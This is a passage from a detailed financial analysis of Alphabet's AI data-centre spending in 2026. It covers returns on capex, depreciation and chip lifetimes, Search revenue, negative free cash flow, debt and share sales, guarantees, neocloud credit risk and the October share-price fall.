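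| Same profit, capex from two quarters earlier | 30.1 | 110.0 | 27% |
| Without an assumed $1.2 billion of quarterly profit on TPU systems | 25.3 | 159.8 | 16% |
| The whole company's extra profit, leaving out last year's fine | 23.5 | 159.8 | 15% |

The calculation uses half the capex because Ashkenazi said Cloud would get just over half of Alphabet's machine-learning compute in 2026. But 38% is too high, because Cloud sells Gemini models that Google trains with computing from the other half.

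Using capex from two quarters earlier allows for the time it takes to put new equipment to work. The right delay is probably longer for buildings and shorter for chips. Any delay raises the estimate, because Alphabet was spending less in earlier quarters.

Sales of TPU systems distort the figures in the other direction. When Google rents out a TPU, the chip counts as capex and the revenue arrives over several years. A TPU that Google sells goes through inventory instead of capex, and its full price becomes revenue at once. Dividing the profit on that sale by Alphabet's capex therefore makes the data centres look more profitable than they are. Multiplying the quarter's figures by four also assumes that Google will sell as many systems every quarter, though Ashkenazi warned in April that this revenue would fluctuate with shipments.

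Alphabet had no such sales in the third quarter of 2025. FN2's *Alphabet Inc. · GOOG · FY2026 Q2 · Calendar Q3 2026* (2026) dates the first revenue from them to the second quarter of 2026. Alphabet hasn't published the amount, so the table assumes $3 billion of sales in the latest quarter at a 40% margin. The true figure could be much larger or smaller. Rijo reports that Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September. Alphabet didn't explain the increase, but it would make sense if large shipments were on the way.

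Cloud's results since March also include Wiz, a security company that Google agreed to buy for $32 billion. The purchase isn't part of capex. Ashkenazi expected Wiz to lower Cloud's margin by a few percentage points for the rest of 2026, so leaving it out would raise the estimated return slightly.

### The profit of the whole company

Cloud's profit leaves out the cost of developing Alphabet's general AI models, which the company records in a central category outside the results of Cloud and Google Services (the segment that contains Search and YouTube). This central category and Other Bets together lost $5.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $9.7 billion a year later. The $3.8 billion increase offset half of Cloud's profit gain, though some of it is unrelated to Gemini because Other Bets includes the driverless-car company Waymo.

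Alphabet's total operating profit includes all these costs, as well as any effect AI has had on Search. It rose 30% between the same two quarters, but the earlier quarter included a $3.5 billion charge for a European fine. Without that charge, profit rose 17%, or $5.9 billion. Cloud added $7.5 billion and Services added $2.2 billion, while everything else reduced profit by $3.8 billion.

Annualized, $5.9 billion a quarter is a 15% return on the $160 billion. Rijo also found that Alphabet's latest quarterly report includes a $1.0 billion charge for two newer European fines. If all of it fell in the third quarter, excluding both charges raises the return to 17%.

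This is a better estimate than the one based on Cloud alone, though it counts every improvement at Alphabet as a return on the new spending, including advertising growth that would have happened anyway. It also doesn't show the recent fall in Alphabet's operating margin, from 36.1% in the first quarter of 2026 to 34% in the second and 31.8% in the third. Kataria notes that the second-quarter margin fell short of analysts' expectations. Depreciation explains only a small part of the fall so far. It rose from 5.5% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 to 6.6% a year later.

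### The depreciation still to come

Alphabet's depreciation still lags far behind its spending. In the third quarter of 2026, capex was 114% higher than a year earlier, but depreciation was only 49% higher, at $8.4 billion.

Most of the gap arises because Alphabet spreads the cost of each purchase over several years. Depreciation also starts only when an asset is ready for use, so chips Alphabet has paid for don't reduce profit while their data centre still lacks electricity.

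Cloud's current profit is still real, because it already accounts for depreciation on the machines that are earning revenue. The danger comes when the new data centres open, because depreciation on them will begin then whether or not customers have arrived.

The yearly depreciation charge depends mainly on how long servers last. In 2023 Alphabet lengthened the life it assumes for them from four years to six, which cut that year's depreciation by $3.9 billion. The next table shows the estimated yearly charge on $200 billion of capex in 2026 and on the $300 billion that Gerut reports for 2027, once everything is in use. The estimates assume that 60% of the spending goes to servers and the rest to assets that last 20 years. The last column adds the $21.1 billion of depreciation that Alphabet recorded in 2025.

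| Life of a server | Charge on 2026 capex, $ billion a year | Charge on 2027 capex, $ billion a year | Both, plus the 2025 charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 24 | 36 | 81 |
| 4 years | 34 | 51 | 106 |
| 3 years | 44 | 66 | 131 |

Alphabet's depreciation charge is now about $33 billion a year. Even if servers are depreciated over six years, it would more than double to $81 billion by about 2028. The true figure could be lower as older servers become fully depreciated, or higher because network equipment doesn't last 20 years.

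Alphabet would need to earn an extra $48 billion a year before depreciation to keep its profit at the current level. That looks manageable because Cloud alone added $30 billion of yearly profit in the past twelve months, after its share of depreciation. If servers last only three years, Alphabet would need an extra $98 billion a year, or 60% of its current operating profit.

The rough return also falls if servers don't last as long. With this mix of assets, $100 of capex costs $12 a year in depreciation if servers last six years, $17 if they last four and $22 if they last three. A return of 19% with six-year servers therefore falls to 14% with four-year servers and 9% with three-year servers. After tax, 9% becomes about 7%, which is less than the 8% cost of capital.

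### How long does an AI chip keep its value?

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, argued in November 2025 that the hyperscalers were overstating their profits. Nvidia releases a much better chip every year or two, and Burry thought the companies were wrong to spread the cost of these chips over five or six years. He estimated that they would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

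One hyperscaler, Amazon, has partly agreed with him. At the start of 2025 it shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the fast development of AI. Later that year, Nadella said Microsoft was spacing out its chip purchases because he didn't want to be stuck with four or five years of depreciation on a single generation.

Companies that own older chips reply that customers still want those chips. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, said in late 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully used. Michael Intrator, chief executive of the neocloud CoreWeave, told CNBC that its Nvidia A100 chips, announced in 2020, were fully booked. He added that when the contract for a batch of H100s expired, CoreWeave rented them out again at 95% of the old price.

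These examples are good evidence against the idea that an AI chip is worthless after three years. But a chip can stay in use for six years while its rental price collapses, as Research Affiliates' figures on H100 rents suggest. Vahdat's old TPUs are useful to Google as long as their work is worth more than the electricity they use, which is a much lower standard than earning back their cost.

Suppose a server costs $60,000 and stays in use for six years, but the cash it earns after running costs falls by 30% a year. (The figures are invented.)

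| $ thousand | Cash earned | Depreciation | Profit in the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 24.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| Year 2 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 6.8 |
| Year 3 | 11.8 | 10.0 | 1.8 |
| Year 4 | 8.2 | 10.0 | −1.8 |
| Year 5 | 5.8 | 10.0 | −4.2 |
| Year 6 | 4.0 | 10.0 | −6.0 |

The server earns $70,600 in total, only $10,600 more than it cost. The average return is about 3% a year, but the accounts show a 23% return in the first year, so a company that had just bought most of its servers would look very profitable.

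Much of Alphabet's equipment is new, because more than 40% of its capex in the six years to September 2026 came in the last twelve months. Its accounts would therefore look much the same today whether its chips will earn well for six years or are following the pattern in the table. The difference will appear when growth in spending slows and the average chip gets older.

A shortage of computing keeps old chips rented, as Intrator's examples show, but a shortage of electricity can lead companies to retire them early, because a new chip usually does far more work for the same power. If Google has only 100 megawatts at a site and new chips would do three times as much work with that power, it may be worth replacing machines that still work. Pichai has named power among Alphabet's constraints, so the shortage that keeps its data centres full could also shorten the working life of their equipment.

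### What AI has done for Search

Alphabet also expects a return from its older businesses. Pichai credited AI investments with the growth in search queries, which rose faster in the third quarter of 2026 than at any time in five years, according to Xinhua. But Search revenue grew by 12%, less than the 15% analysts had expected, Gerut reports. Forrester's *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* (2026) concludes that use of AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search, is growing faster than the revenue from it.

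| Quarter | Search revenue, $ billion | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 56.6 | 15% | 28% |
| Q4 2025 | 63.1 | 17% | 31% |
| Q1 2026 | 60.4 | 19% | 31% |
| Q2 2026 | 63.3 | 17% | 30% |
| Q3 2026 | 63.4 | 12% | 28% |

Search's growth slowed less than the reported figures suggest. Exchange rates added about three percentage points to Alphabet's total growth in the first quarter of 2026, and PPC Land (2026) estimates that they added one point in the second quarter. If Search benefited as much as the rest of the company, its underlying growth was about 16% in both quarters. Search also had a strong third quarter in 2025, which set a higher bar for the next one. Its growth over two years was 28% in both quarters.

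The number and price of clicks on ads give a little more detail. In the third quarter of 2025, paid clicks and the average price of a click both rose 7%, according to Alphabet. A year later clicks rose 8% and the price 4%, as Rijo found in the quarterly report. Compared with the year before, then, the weakness was in prices. But over the first nine months of 2026 clicks rose 11%, with the price again up 4%, so the slowdown during 2026 came from clicks. (The figures also include ads in Gmail, Google Maps and the Play app store.)

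More queries don't necessarily mean more advertising. Only about a fifth of searches have historically been commercial, meaning Google could usefully show an ad beside them. Ashkenazi said in March that people were asking longer questions in the AI products and interacting with them more. Someone who used to search once for a hotel may now ask five questions and still book one room, in which case Google would earn no more from the booking.

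Slower revenue growth also doesn't show that AI has failed. Search has to compete with ChatGPT and other chatbots, and without AI it might have lost users. If the spending prevented a 5% loss of Search revenue, it was worth nearly $13 billion a year, but the accounts would show no growth from it. AI could also be holding revenue back by answering questions so well that fewer people click on ads. Each effect could be large, but total revenue shows only their combined effect.

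To separate them, Google would have to withhold the AI features from a random group of users and compare its revenue from the two groups. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, came closest to giving such a result in October 2025, when he said that searches with AI Overviews, the summaries above the ordinary links, brought in advertising revenue at about the same rate as other searches. That suggests the summaries weren't hurting revenue at the time. His statement doesn't cover AI Mode, where Google was still testing ads.

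Schindler also said in July that advertisers who use Google's AI-powered campaigns get on average 15% more sales or other results from Search at a similar return on their spending (AllMind AI, *Q2 2026 Alphabet Inc Earnings Call*, 2026). The tools may account for only part of that gain, because advertisers who adopt new tools early may already be better at advertising. He said Gemini had made Google's own sales staff more than 10% more productive and that this had brought in hundreds of millions of dollars, which is a small amount compared with $160 billion of capex.

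Google Services as a whole shows little sign yet of a large payoff. Its revenue was $9.2 billion higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Excluding the $3.5 billion fine, operating profit rose by only $2.2 billion and the margin slipped from 42.5% to 40.7%. Part of the margin decline may reflect the cost of defending Search, which could still be worthwhile.

### The spending of 2026 and 2027

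Alphabet's accounts are strong evidence that its past investment has paid off on average. New Constructs puts the company's 2025 return on invested capital at 40%, which would remain high even under quite harsh assumptions about chips. Cloud's profit has tripled since the third quarter of 2025. The capital destruction that Wood forecasts has not happened at Alphabet so far.

Much of that profit, however, came from equipment that Alphabet bought before its spending reached the present level. Its capex totaled about $327 billion in the ten years to 2025. If it spends $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027, it will invest about one and a half times that amount in two years. Google could choose its customers for the earlier equipment while computing was scarce, but it will have to find buyers for the later equipment after the whole industry has expanded.

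An 8% after-tax return on that $500 billion requires about $51 billion a year of additional operating profit, after depreciation. Google Cloud's entire profit is running at $44 billion a year. Cloud could close that gap quickly if it kept growing at its recent pace, and Search could contribute too. But many of the new data centres won't have operated for a full year until 2028 or later, and Alphabet expects most of the revenue from its first TPU hardware contracts in 2027. Cloud's profit could therefore jump that year without showing whether the new data centres are earning enough to justify their cost.

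## Can Alphabet keep paying for the buildout?

Alphabet has to pay for its new data centres well before anyone knows what they will earn. Until 2026 it could do so from the cash its businesses produced, with plenty left over. According to Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the June quarter, it spent $28.3 billion buying back shares in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026 it bought back none and sold nearly $50 billion of new shares.

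Shontell notes that Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time since it went public in 2004. The third quarter was worse, and the fourth probably will be too. Rijo calculates that Alphabet has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion by the end of December to reach its capex forecast for the year.

| 2026, $ billion | Cash from operations | Capex | Free cash flow |
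|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 45.8 | 35.7 | 10.1 |
| Second quarter | 39.1 | 44.9 | −5.9 |
| Third quarter | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Fourth quarter, if operations bring in the same again | 42.3 | 63 to 73 | −21 to −31 |

### How a $26 billion profit became a $9 billion shortfall

Alphabet's third-quarter profit and its free cash flow differ by about $35 billion. The table uses Rijo's figures from the company's accounts, and "other items" is the remainder.

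| Third quarter of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Net profit | 26.5 |
| Paper losses on shares it owns | +9.0 |
| Depreciation | +8.4 |
| Staff pay in shares | +8.6 |
| Other items | +7.2 |
| Working capital | −17.4 |
| Cash from operations | 42.3 |
| Capex | −51.4 |
| Free cash flow | −9.1 |

Capex is the main reason for the shortfall, since only a small part of it has been deducted from profit as depreciation. Working capital, the money a company ties up in unsold goods, bills customers haven't paid and similar items, made the shortfall much worse. It absorbed $17.4 billion in the quarter, whereas a year earlier it released $3.8 billion. If it had released that much again, free cash flow would have been about $12 billion, even at the new level of capex.

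Some of this drain won't recur, such as the $5.2 billion European fine over Android software that Alphabet paid in July. Other parts may last, because a company that sells TPU systems has to build up inventory before customers pay.

At the end of June, Alphabet had $122.8 billion of property and equipment that was not yet in service and so wasn't bringing in cash, up from $78.6 billion six months earlier. It had also received $29.1 billion of property and equipment that it hadn't yet paid for, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. Paying for it will reduce free cash flow in later quarters.

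### What Alphabet raised

Alphabet raised far more than it needed to cover these shortfalls. Over the first nine months of 2026, its capex exceeded its cash from operations by $4.8 billion, but it took in about $147 billion from lenders and investors.

| Money raised in 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Borrowing, January to June | 56.2 |
| Ordinary shares sold to the public in June | 20.5 |
| Ordinary shares sold to Berkshire Hathaway in June | 10.0 |
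| Convertible preferred shares sold in June | 19.0 |
| Notes (a form of bond), July to September | 28.7 |
| New shares, July to September | 12.4 |

Alphabet spent much of the first-half money on things that free cash flow excludes: $33.7 billion on acquisitions, mainly Wiz, and $22.1 billion on stakes in private companies. It kept much of the rest, presumably to pay its 2027 bills.

Alphabet's equity sales in June brought in $49.5 billion, and the total had reached about $62 billion by September, less than the $84.8 billion that Gerut reports it raised in June. Gerut's figure seems to include a programme that lets Alphabet sell up to $40 billion of shares gradually on the stock market, though it had sold none of those by the end of June. The $49.5 billion and $40 billion add up to $89.5 billion, so $84.8 billion may be the size of the package as Alphabet first announced it.

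The sales cost existing shareholders very little. The convertible preferred shares pay 6.25% a year until May 2029, when they convert into ordinary shares. Including those, the June sales will increase the number of shares by roughly 1%. Alphabet also sold at a good time, at about $353 a share. By the close on 29 October, the price was 20% lower.

Debt has grown faster. Long-term debt was $46.5 billion at the end of 2025 and $98.2 billion in June. By September it was $125.1 billion, nearly six times the figure a year earlier, according to ServerNews' *Alphabet не оправдала ожиданий инвесторов по выручке и прибыли* (2026). So far Alphabet can easily afford the interest, which was $1.6 billion in the second quarter, or 4% of operating profit.

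Some of the notes don't fall due until 2126. Long-term debt protects Alphabet from the kind of crisis that ruined Thailand's borrowers in 1997, because a lender who loses confidence can't demand the money back early. But the chips will wear out many decades before 2126, and Alphabet will owe the same amount whether or not they earned anything.

Alphabet also had $242.5 billion of cash and marketable securities in June, almost twice as much as in December, but a fall in technology shares would shrink this reserve. The securities grew by $90 billion, and Alphabet's net purchases explain only about $10 billion of that. The rest must come mostly from higher share prices and private stakes that became publicly traded.

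### What it has promised to spend

Alphabet's purchase commitments rose by more than $200 billion in three months, from $707.0 billion in June to $924.4 billion in its September report. Most of the June total was for long-term supplies of components and manufacturing capacity, which Alphabet expected to receive by 2030.

Rijo also found $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees in the September report. Alphabet has agreed to cover other companies' data-centre bills if the tenants fail to pay, and has made similar promises for power equipment. The guarantees cost Alphabet nothing as long as the tenants pay, but they would become expensive in the crisis Wood describes, when several tenants might fail at once and Google Cloud might also be losing customers.

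Rijo's headline gives a total of $1.08 trillion for all the commitments. The purchase commitments, the guarantees and the $130.5 billion of leases that have not yet started add up to $1.15 trillion, so the headline total presumably leaves out some of the guarantees.

Most of these sums are future capex. A chip that Alphabet has agreed to buy in 2028 is a purchase commitment now and becomes capex on delivery, so adding the commitments to the capex forecasts would count the same money twice. If Alphabet paid the $924.4 billion evenly until the end of 2031, it would owe about $176 billion a year. Its operations generated about $180 billion in cash over the last four quarters. The company can therefore meet its commitments from its own cash, but only by giving up most other uses for it.

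### Where the $300 billion figure comes from

Alphabet has not said how much it will spend in 2027. At the October results, Ashkenazi repeated that capex would increase significantly and promised details with the fourth-quarter results, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Porat had said much the same two weeks earlier.

Gerut writes that capex is expected to reach $300 billion in 2027 but doesn't say who expects it. ServerNews first attributes a plan for more than $300 billion to Ashkenazi, then says the company named no specific sum. It also quotes Jeremy Saltsburg of the investment firm Check Capital, who thought the $300 billion figure might frighten the market. The number was evidently circulating among investors and is best read as their estimate.

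Analysts expect the four largest hyperscalers' combined capex to rise from $723 billion to $993 billion. If Alphabet's share of that total stays the same, about $275 billion is a reasonable estimate of its spending.

The next table shows how much money Alphabet would have to find in 2027. It assumes operations bring in $169 billion in 2026 and that this amount grows in 2027 by either 13%, the rate so far this year, or 30%.

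| Capex in 2027, $ billion | Shortfall if operating cash grows 13% | Shortfall if it grows 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 59 | 30 |
| 275 | 84 | 55 |
| 300 | 109 | 80 |

Dividends, acquisitions and further investments in AI labs would add to this. But even $109 billion is less than Alphabet raised in the first nine months of 2026. The company can probably finance another year of rapid growth if investors are as willing to fund it as they were in June.

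### Could lenders end the boom?

Wood doubts that they will be. His October report, as 龙 describes it, contains several signs that the hyperscalers are using up their own money and leaning on everyone else's:

- The combined free cash flow of the big four fell from $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and analysts expected −$13 billion in the third.
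- Five hyperscalers had issued $229 billion of bonds so far in 2026, compared with $108 billion in the whole of 2025.
- The rating agency Moody's counted $662 billion of data-centre leases in February that the five had signed but not yet begun, up from $152 billion at the end of 2023.
- The credit spreads of Amazon, Google and Meta had widened by 13 to 16 basis points since early June.

A credit spread is the extra interest a company pays compared with a safe government borrower. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so on $100 billion of new debt the widening costs at most $160 million a year, far too little to change anyone's plans. Wood treats the widening as an early warning that lenders are becoming reluctant. It may be one, but spreads can also widen because a company is selling a lot of bonds.

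His stronger point is about how much money the companies need. The analysts' forecasts imply that the four companies will spend $270 billion more in 2027 than in 2026, starting from roughly no free cash flow. Business growth will pay for part of the increase, and investors have to supply the rest. Wood says that AI companies already issue more long-term debt than the US Treasury, while the Federal Reserve is raising interest rates.

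Moody's took a calmer view six months after it counted the leases. *Core resilience and strong growth prospects temper AI capex pressures on hyperscalers* (2026), published in August, argued that the companies' main businesses and growth prospects partly offset the strain of AI spending. Alphabet began the boom with excellent credit ratings. In 2025 Moody's rated it Aa2, its third-highest grade, and S&P rated it AA+, its second-highest. Ratings are opinions about whether lenders will be repaid, and the agencies were badly wrong about mortgage securities before 2008. But those securities depended on the mortgages behind them, whereas Alphabet's lenders have a claim on the profits of Search as well as on the data centres.

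Suppose that from January 2027 nobody would lend to Alphabet or buy its shares. On this year's figures, operations would bring in $169 billion a year. Dividends and the taxes it pays on staff share awards would take about $36 billion, leaving $133 billion for capex. To keep building at the 2026 pace of $200 billion, Alphabet would have to draw $67 billion a year from its reserves, which it could do for more than three years. If it also lost all the revenue that Jefferies attributes to OpenAI and Anthropic, the reserves would last about two years. (This takes June's reserves at face value and assumes no savings on costs.)

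At $300 billion a year, the reserves would run out in less than 18 months even if the labs kept paying. A credit crisis would therefore stop Alphabet from expanding its spending long before it threatened the company. Wood would then be right about the end of the boom, because the chipmakers' share prices depend on further growth in orders. Whether he is also right about capital destruction at Alphabet depends on what the finished data centres earn.

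### Borrowers who can't wait

Shontell's figure of more than $200 billion in private loans to AI-related companies comes from Bulletin 120 of the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by the world's central banks. The bulletin is about the shift in AI funding from cash flow to debt. Alphabet has made that shift too, but private credit funds such as Apollo, KKR and Blue Owl often lend to companies with far less money. Neoclouds, for example, have no Search business to support them in a bad year.

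A neocloud depends on its lenders even if it never loses a tenant. When full, the imaginary data centre brings in $2.2 billion a year after running costs. Suppose again that its owner borrowed $8 billion, but this time has to repay the loan in five equal yearly payments.

| Interest rate | Yearly payment, $ billion | Cash left over, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.90 | 0.30 |
| 9% | 2.06 | 0.14 |
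| 12% | 2.22 | −0.02 |

At 12% interest, the neocloud can't make its debt payments, even with every machine in use and every customer paying on time. Alphabet could borrow the same $8 billion at 12% with little effect on its finances. A shortage of computing helps the neocloud only if it can raise its prices, and it may have promised its customers fixed prices for years.

A longer loan would lower the payments, but the owner would still be repaying it when the chips were old. Many neoclouds therefore count on refinancing, which works as long as lenders think the next few years will be good.

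If some of these companies failed, Alphabet would have to honour some of its guarantees and might also face cheaper competition. A new owner could buy a bankrupt company's machines for a fraction of their original cost and rent them out at prices too low to have repaid the original lender. Several fibre-optic networks changed hands like this after 2001. Alphabet might respond by buying the cheap machines itself, but it would still have paid full price for its own.

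### Why the shares fell

Alphabet's shares fell 7% in July, most likely because of its spending. Cloud and Search revenue were both growing quickly, and nearly every line of the accounts beat expectations, according to Capital Brief (2026). The selling sped up after Ashkenazi raised the capex forecast. Kataria also attributed the fall to the spending and the negative free cash flow.

The much larger fall on 29 October had several causes. Reports of its size differ widely, mainly because journalists measured it at different times.

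| When | Estimated loss of market value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Evening of 28 October, after trading hours | More than $280 billion | Gerut |
| 29 October, 9:35 a.m. | $511 billion | Los Angeles Times, cited by EconoTimes |
| 29 October, 1:30 p.m. | $480 billion | Forbes, cited by EconoTimes |
| 29 October, at the close | About $500 billion | Calculated from the share price |

The main class of Alphabet shares closed at $283.82, down 12.64%, or about $41. Across the 12.23 billion shares that existed in July, that is a loss of $502 billion. Miller (2026), in *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout*, counts it among the largest losses in stock market history. Gerut's article reports an 11% fall, which would have come to about $440 billion, but its dollar figure matches a fall of about 7%, so that figure may date from earlier that evening.

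Alphabet spent less on capex than expected, so the surprise must have been its operating cash flow. ServerNews reports that analysts had forecast $55.1 billion of capex and $2.7 billion of free cash flow, which implies they expected about $58 billion from operations. Alphabet brought in $42 billion, and that shortfall made the same spending plan look riskier to investors.

Investors had other bad news to consider, including the slowdown in Search. MarketWatch's *Why Alphabet's stock could see its worst drop in years* (2026) reports that revenue and earnings per share missed forecasts. The bank analyst Nick Jones thought the results had revived fears about competition from ChatGPT and from Meta's shopping agent. Google Cloud's revenue grew 103% and beat the published forecasts, but Mark Shmulik of Bernstein said that large institutions had hoped for more than 115%.

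Ryan Lee of the fund company Direxion connected the two worries, writing that the cash burn "gets harder to justify" unless AI earns money or the core business grows enough to compensate. His complaint was more specific than Wood's. He wanted Alphabet's existing business to support the spending until AI earned a return, but there were new signs that Search might contribute less than he had assumed.

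Technology shares fell across the market in early November and again in early December. Those falls are weaker evidence about Alphabet because they also hit companies with different plans and finances. Higher interest rates alone can lower the share price of any company whose profits lie far in the future. Anthropic completed a successful share sale two weeks after the November fall, so the market was still open to AI companies.

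A share price reflects what investors expect, and it can fall because they were too hopeful before. Alphabet's $502 billion fall in market value in October was more than twice its capex for 2026. Even if investors had decided that every data centre and server from that year was worthless, that would explain less than half of the fall, so they must also have lowered their expectations of the older businesses or of later spending. None of them had new information about what chips bought in 2026 will earn in 2030. The high price in June calls for the same caution, though Alphabet's supporters could have cited it as approval of the plan.

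The lower share price makes it slightly more expensive for Alphabet to raise money by selling stock. Raising $50 billion would have required about 141 million new shares in June, compared with about 176 million at the end of October. The additional 35 million shares equal 0.3% of the company.

### Rich companies can waste more

Alphabet's ability to pay eases the fear of bankruptcy but not the fear of a bubble, though it is often cited against both. Suppose Alphabet spends $500 billion across 2026 and 2027 and half of it turns out to be worthless. That would waste an enormous amount of capital, but the $250 billion loss would be less than 40% of the $640 billion of shareholders' equity that Alphabet reported in June, and the company would survive with Search, YouTube and its good data centres intact.

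Wealth can even increase the waste. The economist Michael Jensen argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) that managers with more cash than good projects tend to spend it on bad ones. His main example was the American oil industry, which kept paying for exploration in the early 1980s even though drilling earned less than the cost of capital. A small company would have run out of lenders, but the oil companies could use cash from their existing wells.

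Jensen thought debt was a useful discipline because it forces managers to pay out cash instead of reinvesting it. On that view, Alphabet's move to outside money is somewhat reassuring. Porat and her colleagues didn't have to convince anyone else while Search paid for everything, but in June they needed to persuade Berkshire Hathaway and thousands of bond and share buyers to invest, and they succeeded.

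Lenders and shareholders still impose little discipline on the spending. Lenders to a company as strong as Alphabet will be repaid even if the data centres earn very little, so they have little reason to study the return. Shareholders do have a reason, but those outside the company's control group can't vote the plan down. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of Alphabet's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and together have about 59% of the votes. Other shareholders can sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones, but Alphabet's present cash flow would let it build for years without them.
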